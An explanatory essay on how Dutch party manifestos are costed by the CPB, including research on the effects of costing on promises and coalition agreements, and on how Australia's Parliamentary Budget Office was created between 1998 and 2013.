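### Reading the 2025 spending figures

The CPB compared how public spending would change between 2027 and 2030 under each party's plans. The table gives the figures for four parties and the baseline, in billions of euros at 2026 prices. Other spending is the total minus social security. Total spending was 553.2 billion euros in 2026.

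| | Baseline | VVD | D66 | Volt | ChristenUnie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security | 6.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 39.4 | 0.2 |
| Other spending | 24.3 | 18.8 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 30.2 |
| **Total spending** | **30.4** | **20.6** | **49.4** | **77.2** | **30.4** |
| Taxes on households | 9.4 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 59.4 | −0.4 |
| Taxes on businesses | 2.2 | 0.9 | 10.0 | −31.3 | 9.6 |
| **Total taxes** | **11.8** | **3.9** | **19.3** | **31.1** | **11.8** |

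Spending rises by 30.4 billion in the baseline, which assumes no new policy, so the VVD's increase of 20.6 billion is a saving of 9.8 billion by comparison. Health spending rises by 16.1 billion in the baseline and by 6.4 billion under the VVD, so the party can truthfully say that it would spend 6.4 billion more on care, and its opponents that it would cut 9.7 billion. To avoid confusion, the CPB includes the baseline when it compares parties and leaves it out in the chapters on individual parties, so comparing a figure from one part of the report with a figure from the other gives a false result.

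D66 would spend 19 billion more than the baseline, on defence, education, transport and climate, among other things. Volt, a pro-European party, would spend 46.8 billion more than the baseline, but 33.3 billion of that is social security. It would replace almost all tax credits and means-tested allowances with a fixed payment to every household, which makes it appear to want a far larger state than any other party.

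An invented household illustrates the effect on the totals. It owes 10,000 euros in income tax, but a tax credit reduces the bill by 4,000. It pays 6,000, and the state records 6,000 in revenue and no spending. The state then abolishes the credit and pays the household 4,000 euros instead. The household has the same amount left, and the state needs to borrow the same amount. But the state's accounts now show 10,000 in revenue and 4,000 in spending, both 4,000 higher than before.

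Volt's plan would raise taxes on households by 59.4 billion, six times the rise in the baseline, and return much of that to them through the new payment. Excluding social security, Volt's spending would rise by 37.8 billion, less than D66's 43.5 billion.

Volt would abolish all the contributions that employers pay, which is why taxes on businesses fall by €31.3 billion. Compared with the baseline, its total spending rises by €46.8 billion and total taxes by €19.3 billion, leaving a gap of €27.5 billion before the economy responds.

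The form of a payment can greatly affect how much a party appears to spend. The ChristenUnie too would replace most allowances and tax credits, but with a refundable tax credit, meaning that people who owe too little tax to use all of it receive the rest in cash. The 2030 table above counts only that cash part as spending and the rest as a tax cut, so the party's total spending rises by exactly as much as in the baseline, and Volt appears to spend far more. The CPB's long-term figures follow European accounting rules, which treat the whole credit as spending. In those figures the ChristenUnie has the highest public spending of all ten parties in 2060, at 52.0 per cent of national income against 46.5 per cent in the baseline. The credit accounts for the entire difference of 5.5 points.

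The three parties that want such a reform are choosing a simpler system with a weaker incentive to work. The CPB expects all three reforms to reduce hours worked in the long run. It also found that they produce unusually large differences within income groups, because they replace targeted support with general payments.

### Objections to the models

GroenLinks and the SP had criticised the CPB's models from the left before they joined. In 2025 some of the criticism came from the right. *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA en benadelen JA21*, a column on the Dutch opinion site Wynia's Week, accuses the CPB in its title of helping GroenLinks-PvdA and harming JA21. Its technical complaint is that the CPB measures every party against the same trend in economic growth. By contrast, the column says, Britain's independent fiscal institution, the Office for Budget Responsibility,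 first works out how a set of plans would change the trend itself.

The complaint is partly right. The CPB does allow for effects on the supply of labour, as the JA21 example shows, but it mostly leaves productivity out of its growth figures. A party that invests in schools or research, or lowers taxes on investment, may raise output per hour over the decades, but its growth figure for 2027 to 2030 will not include this. In 2023 the CPB explained that such effects are indirect, slow and hard to quantify. The omission is small over four years. If a plan raised growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, national income would be 0.4 per cent higher after four years, but about 3.5 per cent higher after thirty-five. The complaint therefore applies most strongly to the debt figures for 2060.

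The CPB uses the same growth trend for every party, but in 2025 it also used a separate model to estimate how their education plans would change people's skills. It estimated that skills would improve under the plans of GroenLinks-PvdA, D66, Volt and JA21 and decline under the VVD's. It published these results only as arrows, so readers can't convert them into effects on growth. Giving each party its own growth trend would go further, but it could also bring back the disputes over growth that a common baseline is supposed to prevent.

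The choice of model matters most when a party proposes large changes. The CPB acknowledges that it calibrated most of its models on past data and that they suit limited changes to existing policy. It therefore judges whether the model fits each measure, corrects results where its experts think that necessary, and flags those that are more uncertain than usual.

Volt's plans test this approach. Before the economy responds, they worsen the budget balance by 2.3 per cent of national income, which would bring the deficit to 4.8 per cent in 2030. The CPB puts the deficit at 3.0 per cent because it expects the response to recover 1.8 points of that loss. The recovery probably comes from tax on higher wages, since real growth would be lower than in the baseline. Employers would no longer pay contributions, and wages would rise by 5.5 per cent a year instead of 3.3. It is uncertain how much of the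 saving Dutch employers would pass on, because the recent data contain nothing comparable. If they passed on less than the wage equation predicts, the deficit would be higher. For D66 the same uncertainty affects only half a percentage point.

Other effects are missing because the method isn't designed to include them. The purchasing power figures exclude subsidies for insulation or heat pumps. They include a higher fuel duty only through the general price level, so a family with two cars and a family without one appear to lose equally. The analysis of the investment climate leaves out safety, the speed of permits and the overloaded electricity grid, all of which the CPB considers important. Since 2023 the CPB has covered more subjects, such as income security and unpaid work. To keep the larger workload manageable, it simplified some calculations and left out smaller interactions between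 measures.

The remaining objection is false precision. *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau* (Jaspers, 2025) reports that Frans Timmermans, the leader of GroenLinks-PvdA, attacked the VVD on television by claiming that its manifesto would push more than 150,000 people into poverty by 2030, while his own party would lift 170,000 out of it. The headline poverty figures in the CPB's report are percentages: 2.6 per cent of people in the baseline, 3.5 under the VVD and 1.6 under GroenLinks-PvdA. In a population of about 18 million, the differences from the baseline come to roughly 160,000 and 180,000 people.

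So Timmermans had the size of the effects about right, but he presented them as a prediction, which the CPB had explicitly said they were not. The VVD will never govern alone, and the CPB doesn't expect the party's measures to take effect on the assumed schedule. Rounding also adds error. Each percentage can be off by 0.05 points, so the difference between two of them can be off by 0.1 points, or some 18,000 people, even if the model is exactly right.

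The CPB has taken several steps against this kind of reading. It rounds to one decimal. It also reports the share of its simulations in which debt in 2060 exceeds certain levels. For debt above 100 per cent of national income, that share is 75 per cent in the baseline, 60 per cent for the VVD and 89 per cent for NSC. For nine indicators, which do not include poverty, it uses a five-point scale of arrows that hides small differences. A deficit within 0.3 percentage points of the baseline counts as unchanged, as does a debt within 10 points. As a result, six of the ten parties are shown with the same deficit as the baseline.

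## What costing did to Dutch parties' promises

Because parties can revise their measures after seeing the CPB's figures, a costing can change a promise before the public hears it. The first three parties changed their plans this way in 1986, and GroenLinks did so before the 1994 election. How often this happens, and how much parties change their plans, is unknown because the talks are secret. Comparing each party's first list of measures in 2023 with its final one would isolate the effect of the costing fairly well, because the economy, the party leaders and their rivals hardly changed in the five weeks between the two lists. Only the CPB and the parties could make this comparison.

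According to Bolhuis, people usually assume that costing discourages unrealistic promises and makes manifestos and coalition agreements more realistic and detailed, but little empirical research has tested this.

### No uncosted elections to compare

The CPB kept no database of its costings, and the older reports existed only on paper, so Bolhuis compiled the figures by hand. His dataset covers the nine manifesto costings between 1986 and 2017 and the nine costings of the coalition agreements that followed. He kept the 32 measures that the CPB had reported consistently enough. Ten are categories of public spending, eight concern taxes and the budget, four describe the economy and public finances as a whole, and ten cover purchasing power, for which the figures start only in 1998. He analysed the nine parties that had taken part at least twice.

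These data cannot show what Dutch manifestos would have looked like without costing, because the CPB published no such figures before 1986 and none for later manifestos that were not costed. Much else changed in the same years. European deficit limits arrived in the 1990s, the vote split among more parties, and the economy went through booms and a deep recession. A trend since 1986 can therefore show that promises changed, but not that the CPB caused the change. The absence of an expected trend is a little more informative. If costing was expected to bring parties closer together and they moved apart, either it has no such effect or other changes outweighed it.

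Bolhuis could make one real before-and-after comparison, on the length of coalition talks. Van Geest and Hers had written that costings make these talks much easier. The talks have been about 5 per cent shorter since 1986, but they also involved fewer parties (2.8 on average, against 3.6 in the earlier talks he used for comparison), which should shorten them anyway. The final phase, under the last person appointed to lead the talks, became about 95 per cent longer. Bolhuis therefore rejected the idea that costing had made negotiations easier. He suspects that negotiators began to bargain over more detail and reopened deals each time the CPB sent them a new calculation. The agreements may still be better as a result, but the length of the talks doesn't measure their quality.

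### Were the promises more specific and better funded?

The lists that parties submit to the CPB are specific by design. The best contrast is the LPF, which entered government in 2002 without a costing. Bolhuis could not include its plans in his calculations for that year because its manifesto had no financial annex and he found no way to convert its few economic proposals into figures. But the party was only months old, so inexperience could explain this just as well as the lack of a costing.

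This precision may not last beyond the election. Negotiators often settle on wording that everyone can accept, and Bolhuis found that coalition agreements were often less concrete than the plans the parties had submitted to the CPB. The CPB had costed the plans of all three parties in the 2007 coalition, but their agreement lacked the detail it needed to assess purchasing power.

The PVV, the VVD, NSC and the farmers' party BBB formed the 2024 coalition, but only the VVD had taken part in the 2023 costing. They published their agreement first, and the lower house then asked for an analysis. In its *Analyse hoofdlijnenakkoord 2025-2028* (2024), the CPB had to fill many gaps. It often did not know how the parties meant to spend extra money, and it made its own assumption about the design of the income tax cut. It also applied its usual limits to general cuts and to savings that the state could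 not enforce by itself.

The budget figures weaken this apparent point in favour of costed manifestos. The coalition's plans would cut spending by 4.7 billion euros in 2028 and raise taxes by 0.3 billion, leaving a deficit of 2.7 per cent of national income that year, compared with 3.2 per cent in the baseline. So four parties, three of them without a costed manifesto, still agreed on a package that would reduce the 2028 deficit. They put the popular measures first, and the deficit in 2025 would rise from 2.1 to 2.8 per cent. The EU's 3 per cent limit and the prospect that the CPB would examine the agreement probably both influenced the package.

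For the period up to 2017, Bolhuis compared the parties' costed plans with the advice of the Studiegroep Begrotingsruimte, a group of senior officials that recommends a budget target for the next government. The parties' average target followed the advice closely from one election to the next, with a correlation of 0.91, but was looser by about 0.5 per cent of national income. The coalition agreements were only 0.07 points worse than the coalition parties' own costed plans. When the CPB published a gloomier budget forecast during the talks, negotiators usually added savings that were not in their manifestos, but almost never enough to cover the shortfall.

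The promises about the overall budget were fairly reliable, and much stricter in bad times than in good ones. In a downturn, parties at least partly followed officials' advice to reduce the deficit. In a boom, officials advised keeping the budget balance stable, but parties spent more or cut taxes. Bolhuis wrote in ESB that the 2017 coalition went directly against the advice. A costing shows voters how large the deficit would be, but it does not stop a party from choosing a larger one.

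### Did the parties converge?

Costing might make parties' plans more alike, because every party has to satisfy the same officials, who use the same models. Bolhuis tested this by calculating the parties' average distance from the group average on each measure in each election.

Suppose three parties want to change spending by −4, −1 and +2 billion euros. The average is −1 billion, and the parties' positions are 3, 0 and 3 billion away from it, so the mean distance is 2 billion. Some elections later, they want changes of −2, −1 and 0 billion. The average is still −1 billion, but the mean distance has fallen to about 0.7 billion, so the parties have converged.

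Between 1986 and 2017 the parties converged on 7 measures, stayed about as far apart on 5 and diverged on 19, including total spending, education, health and the overall tax burden. Bolhuis rejected the idea that costing had made them more alike.

Part of the divergence comes from new parties taking part. If two newcomers that want −9 and +7 billion join the three parties in the example, the average is still −1 but the mean distance from it rises to 3.6, even though the original three have moved closer together. GroenLinks, the SP and the PVV similarly joined at the edges of the political spectrum. But the CDA, the PvdA and the VVD also diverged at times. They had been converging until the financial crisis, when they disagreed about how far to cut spending. They came closer again in 2012 and moved apart in 2017. Bolhuis thinks the economy and electoral calculation explain these swings better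 than the CPB's costing does.

On the measures where parties did converge, costing is not the only possible explanation. European deficit rules could explain why their budget balances became more alike, and public concern about the environment could explain why their environmental spending did.

His data also contain only totals, so, as he acknowledges, parties could have picked the same kinds of measures without the totals becoming more alike. The 2025 edition shows how that can happen. According to the CPB, seven of the ten parties chose to stop adding new treatments to the basic health insurance package, to limit quality improvements in nursing homes, or both. Eight of the ten planned exactly the same increase in defence spending by 2030, 6.3 billion euros above the baseline, and six planned to reach 19.3 billion by 2035. The NATO spending target led to the agreement on defence, and costing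 only made it easy to see.

### Long-run finances

In 2006 the CPB began reporting how each manifesto would affect the sustainability of public finances, meaning whether the state could go on paying for its existing policies as the population ages. It hoped this would lead parties to aim more deliberately for sound long-run finances, but Bolhuis found no strong effect up to 2017. Coalition agreements improved sustainability by 0.67 per cent of national income less than the coalition parties' costed plans would have, although the agreements of 2010 and 2012 account for most of the gap.

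Sustainability also had a correlation of 0.98 with the deficit at the end of the government's term. Bolhuis concludes that sustainability was mostly a by-product of the measures negotiators chose to meet their target for the next four years. The correlation rests on only four agreements, but it is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Bolhuis also gives the parties some credit for keeping the long-run finances under control, contrary to what theories about short-sighted politicians would predict.

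### Measures that score well

A party can also respond to a costing by choosing measures because of how the CPB counts them. General cuts to public administration are the most suspicious case. They save money on paper, no particular group of voters feels them directly, and the CPB accepts them up to a maximum. Bolhuis calls them "free money" and suggests that parties have an incentive to claim the maximum every time. If they did, their savings would bunch at the limit. Public administration is one of the few categories where the parties converged, and in 2025 all of them except GroenLinks-PvdA and D66 included a general cut. On average, coalitions spent 0.08 per cent of national income more on public administration than their parties' costed plans implied. This evidence fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a party might also sincerely want a smaller civil service.

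Something similar may have happened with couples. The plans converged on the purchasing power of households with two earners. Bolhuis points out that a party can easily raise employment in the CPB's results by rewarding the lower-earning partner for working more, since that partner responds most to the financial gain. But he also mentions a simpler motive for the convergence on low and middle incomes, which is that these groups have a lot of votes.

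The baseline can also make a measure attractive. The CPB assumes that the quality of health care keeps improving under existing policy and that this costs money. A party that closes the basic insurance package to new treatments is therefore credited with a large saving, up to 7.7 billion euros in the long run, without taking away anything that patients have now. Limiting quality improvements in nursing homes can save up to 5 billion euros. These savings grow mostly after the government's term, and so after the next election. An honest party worried about the cost of ageing would choose these measures as well, so readers cannot infer a party's motive from the results.

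The figures the CPB omits probably matter as much as those it includes. In 2010 the election came early, and the report lacked nearly all the figures on growth and purchasing power for the next four years, although it did cover sustainability and long-run employment. A party could therefore show the long-term benefits of a drastic reform without showing who would lose income first. The CPB regretted the omission because the proposals were so far-reaching. The CPB and PBL published an external evaluation in 2012, and Bolhuis reports that the evaluators criticised the 2010 edition as "unbalanced". The parties made sharper choices in 2010, which he attributes to the crisis. The missing figures may have contributed, but a single election is not enough to separate the two effects.

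In 2021 politicians, economists and civil servants criticised the CPB's methods (Bolhuis 2021). One of them was the member of parliament Pieter Omtzigt, who argued in a book against the use of models. He later founded the party NSC, which submitted its own plans for assessment with those models in 2025.

### Voters and journalists

There is little evidence that voters use the results. Bolhuis says that taking part seems to limit a party's electoral risks, but he finds no evidence that it wins extra votes. His data don't show whether anyone read the reports.

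Voters might hear the results without opening the report, because politicians such as Frans Timmermans and journalists such as Frank Hendrickx use them. These examples don't show how many voters hear the results, or whether hearing them changes their vote. This may not matter much for how parties behave, since GroenLinks joined without any proof that voters cared.

### From costed manifesto to coalition agreement

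A costed promise still has to survive coalition talks before it becomes policy. To see how well promises survived, Bolhuis needed one figure for what the parties in a coalition had promised together. He took the average of their costed plans, weighted by the seats they won. In the 2007 coalition the CDA had 41 seats, the PvdA 33 and the ChristenUnie 6. If they had promised to raise spending on something by 1, 3 and 2 billion euros, the weighted average would be:

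(41 × 1 + 33 × 3 + 6 × 2) / 80 = 1.9 billion

He then compared this average with the agreement in two ways. The correlation over all nine elections shows whether agreements rose and fell with the promises, and the average difference shows whether they ended up at the same level. Both are necessary because if coalitions always spent 0.4 billion more than promised, the correlation would be perfect even though they missed the promise every time.

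Most of the correlations were above 0.6, and the one for total spending was 0.95. Clear exceptions included education, at 0.42, and taxes on businesses, at −0.43, where coalitions tended to do the opposite of what their parties had promised.

Bolhuis describes the costed manifestos as an agenda for the coalition talks. That is plausible, but the correlations alone are not enough to show it, and he partly acknowledges this when he says that they do not prove a cause. With nine elections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test. With the five elections that have full purchasing power figures, it has to exceed about 0.88. The economy also affects both the parties' promises and the coalition agreement. Before almost every election, the parties already broadly agreed on whether total spending should rise or fall, depending on whether times were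 good or bad. The promises and the coalition agreement could therefore move together even if no negotiator looked at the CPB's report.

The levels of spending and taxation differed from the parties' plans in the same direction under coalitions of very different political colours. Total spending was higher than promised by an average of 0.39 per cent of national income, or about 3 billion euros according to the trade publication Nextens. Taxes on households were 0.52 per cent of national income above the parties' costed plans. Nearly all parties had promised households considerable tax relief, but households often got a tax rise instead. From 2006 onwards, businesses did better than the manifestos suggested.

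Bolhuis explains this mainly by every coalition partner's power to block proposals. Each party shields its own voters from spending cuts, and the negotiators then protect the budget balance by dropping the tax relief. He also cites research by Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, who used the CPB's costings since 2002 to work out how much weight each party gave to different incomes. The parties favoured the middle class over people on benefits or low wages in their manifestos, but did the reverse in coalition agreements.

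These comparisons are still imperfect because the CPB updates its baseline during the talks, and Bolhuis lacked the data to correct for this in spending, taxes and purchasing power. He argues that the gaps are too large and too regular for the updates to explain.

### D66, the VVD and the CDA, 2025 to 2026

Bolhuis presented his patterns as rules that analysts could use to predict later agreements. The early 2026 agreement between D66, the VVD and the CDA can serve as a test because it falls outside his data. These parties won 26, 22 and 18 seats in October 2025. The table compares the spending and tax changes that the CPB calculated for each party, minus the baseline, with the CPB and PBL's analysis of the agreement. All figures are for 2030, in billions of euros. The weighted average follows Bolhuis's method.

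| Change from baseline | D66 | VVD | CDA | Weighted average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Health | −7.4 | −9.7 | −5.6 | −7.7 | −7.9 |
| Social security | −0.2 | −4.3 | 0.7 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| Education | 5.1 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Transport | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| **Total spending** | **19.0** | **−9.8** | **4.8** | **5.5** | **2.7** |
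| **Total taxes** | **7.5** | **−7.9** | **2.3** | **0.9** | **5.8** |

The two sets of figures have different baselines and different assumptions about when measures start, so small differences mean little. Health and education still ended up very close to the weighted average, although the parties had started far apart. On education, D66 wanted 5.1 billion more than the baseline and the VVD 1.5 billion less.

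Defence is the easiest promise to trace. All three parties submitted the same increase for 2030 and the same 19.3 billion for 2035. The agreement has 8.1 billion in 2030 and 19.3 billion in 2035, so they kept the promise and brought part of it forward.

Only the VVD had submitted an increase in the state pension age. The agreement ties the pension age fully to life expectancy, which makes pension spending grow more slowly than in the baseline. D66 and the CDA had both submitted plans to phase out the tax relief on mortgage interest, the CDA over thirty years, and the VVD had not. Wynia's Week's *De Jetten coalitie zet in op economische groei* reported from the presentation of the agreement that the relief stays as it is. The VVD got its way on both measures, although its two partners together had twice as many seats. An average of totals such as the one in the table does not show this kind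 of result.

All three parties had promised more money for transport, but the agreement adds none in 2030. The CPB and PBL mention extra investment in public infrastructure, so some of the money may fall in other years or under other headings.

Under the agreement, taxes rise by 4.9 billion euros more than the weighted average of the parties' plans. That is roughly 0.4 per cent of national income, close to the average gap of 0.38 per cent that Bolhuis found. Households bear most of the increase. The VVD's plan had put household taxes 6.4 billion below the baseline, and D66's had put them 1.6 billion below it. The agreement raises them by 4.0 billion, mainly because the government will raise the income thresholds for higher tax rates by less than usual. The coalition calls this a "freedom contribution" and links it to defence.

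His rules on spending and redistribution did worse. He would have predicted more spending than the parties had promised, but the agreement has less. Coalitions in his data usually softened cuts to social security, but this one deepened them. Lower incomes also lose slightly more than higher ones, partly because the agreement raises the health insurance deductible to 520 euros in 2030. The coalition has only 66 of the 150 seats, so opposition parties may still change much of this.

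The long-run figures differ most from what the costed manifestos might have led readers to expect. The VVD's plans would have cut public debt in 2060 by 19 points of national income. The CPB named NSC, the SGP and Volt as the parties that would let the debt rise further, and none of them joined this coalition. Yet the coalition agreement raises the debt by 19 points, from 118 to 137 per cent of national income. Defence spending grows until 2035, and large sums for housing, climate and nitrogen follow in the 2030s, while the savings on pensions and health care build up slowly.

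At the same time, the deficit at the end of the term falls by 0.2 percentage points, to 2.2 per cent. This is an exception to the link that Bolhuis found between the two, but it fits his view that negotiators care most about the deficit at the end of their term. In its analysis of the 2024 agreement, the CPB had ignored amounts planned for after the term, on the principle that a government cannot rule beyond its end. If the analysis of the 2026 agreement had stopped at 2030, it would have reported a slightly smaller deficit and a debt only 0.2 points higher.

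## How Australia came to have a Parliamentary Budget Office, 1998 to 2013

Before the PBO opened in 2012, an Australian party that wanted an official costing of its election promises had to get one from public servants who worked for the government. The Coalition, the long-standing alliance of the Liberal Party and the Nationals, created this service under John Howard through the *Charter of Budget Honesty Act 1998*.

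During the caretaker period, the Prime Minister could ask the heads of the Treasury and the Department of Finance to cost any policy that the government had publicly announced. The Treasury worked out the effect on revenue, and Finance worked out the effect on spending. They had to publish the result before polling day, or announce that they lacked the time or the information. The Leader of the Opposition could also request costings, but only through the Prime Minister, and the officials had no authority to start work unless the Prime Minister agreed. An opposition leader who thought the Prime Minister was abusing this power could not go to court, because the Charter created no enforceable rights.

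### Why oppositions distrusted the Charter

The scheme was meant to make elections fairer. A government can ask its officials to cost ideas all year round, and the Charter offered the opposition some of the same help for a few weeks. *Role of the proposed Parliamentary Budget Office*, a chapter of a 2011 Parliament of Australia committee report, explains why this help was less useful than it seemed.

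The opposition had to announce a policy before the departments could cost it, and the departments had to publish the result. The party therefore learned the official cost of its promise at the same time as its opponents, in the middle of a campaign, when it could no longer quietly change the design. Stephen Bartos, who had written a paper on budget integrity for the Business Council of Australia, told the committee that this was the wrong time to cost a policy, because people need to test an idea, see what it costs and amend it if it is too expensive. The government could do all this in private.

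The scheme also left parties little time. The departments publish an updated budget outlook within ten days of the formal start of an election, and a careful opposition would wait for it before finishing its costings. Because campaigns can be as short as 33 days, this could leave little more than three weeks to submit policies and get the results. Parties often submitted policies too late for the departments to finish before the vote, and the committee suspected that some did this on purpose to avoid scrutiny. Minor parties and independents could not use the scheme.

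Labor, which returned to power in 2007, admitted that the Charter was "heavily biased in favour of the government of the day". It promised to let both sides request costings for up to a year before an election. A review of its plans pointed out that the same officials could end up working for the government and the opposition at once, on policies that neither had announced. The old rules still applied at the 2010 election, when the departments published 128 costings and about 300 of their staff worked on the process. But no party had to submit its most expensive promises, or enough promises for voters to work out a total. In its 2010 briefing for the incoming government, the Treasury itself wrote that the process had "not stood the test of time", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Rationale for a Parliamentary Budget Office*, another chapter of the committee's report.

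The theory that people should distrust silence works badly under such rules. Voters could not tell whether an opposition that avoided the Treasury was hiding a bad figure or had good reason to avoid a process that its main opponent controlled.

### The "black hole" of 2010

Before the August 2010 election the Coalition, then in opposition under Tony Abbott, claimed that its promises would improve the budget by 11.5 billion Australian dollars over four years. Neither side won a majority, so a few independents and a Green would decide who governed. The Treasury briefed three of the independents, Tony Windsor, Rob Oakeshott and Bob Katter, on the costs of both sides' promises. RNZ's *Treasury finds $10b hole in Coalition's costings* (2010) reported that the Treasury had found a gap of more than 10 billion dollars. According to the news site Crikey, the Treasury put the improvement at between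 860 million and 4.5 billion dollars, which implies a gap of between 7.0 and 10.6 billion.

Some of the errors were accounting mistakes rather than matters of economic judgement. The Conversation's *Labor's costings broadly check out*, written years later, lists double counting, savings calculated over the wrong period and spending from funds that did not contain the money. The Coalition also planned to sell Medibank Private, a state-owned health insurer. According to Martin (2010), in *Coalition costings*, it counted the interest the state would save by paying off debt with the proceeds, but not the dividends the state would lose. For example, if a state-owned company sold for 4 billion dollars and the state paid 5 per cent interest on its debt, the state would save 200 million dollars a year in interest. If the company had been paying the state 150 million a year in dividends, the budget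 would gain only 50 million a year, not 200 million.

The Coalition did not accept the finding. Otago Daily Times' *Aust coalition has $10bn hole in pledges* reported that the Coalition stood by its projected savings and said that in government it could change how the Treasury made its calculations. A different method might explain some of the gap, since the Treasury's own range was wide, but the dividends would still be lost.

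The independents who would choose the government saw the result only after the election. SBS reported that Windsor told the broadcaster ABC he now probably understood why Abbott had not wanted to release the numbers. He described Labor's promises as "about on line". Another independent, Andrew Wilkie, supported Labor, and Martin thought the Coalition had lost Wilkie's vote because of the costings. Nobody can know whether the costings changed the outcome, because the independents wanted many other things as well.

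### The independents' bargain

Politicians had been calling for a parliamentary budget office since the 1980s, mostly while in opposition. In 2005, when Labor was in opposition, Julia Gillard argued that all members of parliament should have fair access to budget projections. In 2009, when Labor was in government, it responded to a similar proposal by saying that the Parliamentary Library already did the job. The Coalition's leader, Malcolm Turnbull, called for such an office that year, and Abbott included it in the Coalition's 2010 platform. Parkinson's review concluded that the office was created only when members outside the major parties held the balance of power and brought it about.

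Labor, by then under Gillard, needed those members' support to stay in government. The Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry into the proposed Parliamentary Budget Office* records that Labor promised a budget office in its agreements with the Greens on 1 September 2010, Wilkie on 2 September, and Windsor and Oakeshott on 7 September. The independents from country electorates had also negotiated an Agreement for a Better Parliament with both Labor and the Coalition, so both sides had promised the office before anyone knew who would form the government. The agreement said the office should provide costings to all members, "especially non-government members", and left its design to a special parliamentary committee.

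The ten members of that committee came from Labor, the Liberals, the Nationals and the Greens, except for Oakeshott, an independent. They received 25 submissions, held three public hearings in February 2011 and presented a unanimous report in March. The Parliament of Australia's *Foreword* to the report lists 28 recommendations, including funding of at least 6 million dollars a year and more in election years.

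The hardest question was whether the new office should cost promises during campaigns. The Treasury and Finance preferred to keep that work and let the office serve members between elections. They warned that two sets of costings would confuse voters and waste scarce staff. They also warned that the departments might find after an election that the winning party's platform cost much more than the office had estimated, which could start a public argument over whose figures were right. The committee acknowledged that the office's costings might sometimes be less rigorous. But it expected opposition parties to submit more policies if they had an alternative to the departments, so it recommended giving the office the task. To avoid competing estimates, it proposed that the office and the departments should never both cost the same promise.

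The committee also disagreed with the Coalition about forecasting. The Coalition gave the committee a draft law under which the office would make medium and long-term budget projections, and it also supported a role for the office in economic forecasting. Bartos objected that two sets of forecasts would always differ slightly because their makers would choose different assumptions, and that the media would turn each small difference into a scandal. The committee recommended that the office comment on the government's forecasts without producing its own.

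### The 2011 Act

The government introduced its bill in August 2011. Penny Wong, the Finance Minister, presented it as an answer to the previous year's dispute. In *Parliamentary Budget Office Legislation Introduced*, she accused the Coalition of trying to hide an $11 billion shortfall.

The Coalition's members of the committee had signed the unanimous report, but the Coalition's treasury spokesman, Joe Hockey, opposed the bill. The evidence for what he said comes mainly from his opponents. In a press release, Treasury's *Hockey Says 'Trust Me' on $70 Billion Black Hole* (2011), the Labor Treasurer quoted Hockey telling parliament that, under the bill, the Coalition would submit its costings to neither the Treasury nor the PBO before the election. The Treasurer accused him of wanting a version that would hide election costings from the public. Another release six days later (Treasury, 2011)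 included part of a television interview in which Hockey agreed that the private sector would cost the Coalition's policies. Labor had an interest in making this look like secrecy, but the bill did keep the rule in the Charter that oppositions had disliked most, that any costing requested during the campaign would become public.

Parliament passed the bill, and the *Parliamentary Service Amendment (Parliamentary Budget Officer) Act 2011* became law on 4 December. The PBO was established on 15 February 2012 with 24.9 million dollars over four years, slightly more than the committee's minimum. The Speaker of the House and the President of the Senate appoint the Parliamentary Budget Officer for four years, with the approval of the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, and nobody may serve more than eight years. The Speaker and the President cannot tell the officer how to do a costing,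 and they can remove an officer for misbehaviour or incapacity only if both houses request it.

The Act also fixed part of the Charter. Leaders of parties with at least five members of parliament could now use the Treasury and Finance service, which continues alongside the PBO. A party cannot ask both for a costing of the same policy during a campaign, so it cannot compare two estimates and publicise the lower one. For costing purposes, the caretaker period now lasts until the government has clearly won re-election or a new one has taken office, rather than ending when the polls close. If another election produced no majority, parties could have promises costed in public while they negotiated.

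#### Confidential before the campaign, public during it

The Act exempts the PBO from freedom of information requests to protect the confidentiality of costing requests made outside the caretaker period. This mattered because departments had been costing policies for the Greens and independents under Labor's 2010 agreements, and some of those figures had become public through freedom of information requests. The PBO publishes a costing if the member does not ask for confidentiality.

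A member can therefore have a policy costed, change it and have it costed again, which only governments could do before. The Dutch CPB gives parties a similar chance to revise in private, but once a party goes through with the exercise, the CPB publishes the results for all its measures. An Australian party can have fifty policies costed in secret and announce only the favourable results, or none at all. The Act's one safeguard against this is that the officer may make a public statement to clarify a response that was meant to be confidential, if satisfied that the public interest requires it.

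Any unfinished request lapses when the caretaker period begins. From then on, only a party leader, a member authorised by the leader, or a sitting independent who is standing again can submit a new one, and the costing becomes public. If the PBO cannot finish a costing before polling day, it has to announce that. It also publishes any withdrawal of a request by a party.

#### Consent

During a campaign, the Act lets a party request costings only of its own policies. Between elections, it lets any member request a costing of "a policy or a proposed policy", without specifying whose. So the rule against costing a policy in the name of a party that has not taken part is the PBO's own, and Parkinson traces it to the PBO's duty to be non-partisan.

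When a member's request closely resembles a rival's policy, the PBO asks the member to describe the proposal as their own and supply the details. If the member can't or won't, the PBO gives the request a lower priority. It makes an exception for policies that the government has announced but not yet included in the baseline.

The rule protects accuracy as well as neutrality. The cost of a subsidy depends on who qualifies, when it starts and whether it rises with inflation. A rival can only guess at details the party has not disclosed, so a costing based on those guesses would be an official estimate of a policy nobody had proposed. *Government Humiliated By Treasury And PBO On Coalition Costings* (2013) reported, for example, that Labor ministers released confidential minutes from the Treasury, Finance and the PBO during the 2013 campaign to support a claim that the Coalition's costings had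 a 10 billion dollar hole. All three bodies issued statements that day challenging the claim.

### The compulsory report of 2013

The 2011 Act had removed most of the good reasons for an opposition to avoid costing, but parties could still avoid it. A party could have its policies costed in secret, submit nothing during the campaign and publish a total calculated by a private firm. Hockey had announced that the Coalition would do something very like this. Even if a party submitted many policies, nobody had to add up their costs.

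Adding up the costs of a party's promises is a separate calculation, because promises affect each other. Suppose people pay 30 per cent tax on 100 billion dollars of income, which raises 30 billion. A party promises to increase the rate to 33 per cent, which by itself would raise 3 billion more, and to exempt 10 billion of that income, which by itself would lose 3 billion. Together, the promises would raise 33 per cent of 90 billion, or 29.7 billion, so the package would cost 0.3 billion even though the separate costings add up to zero.

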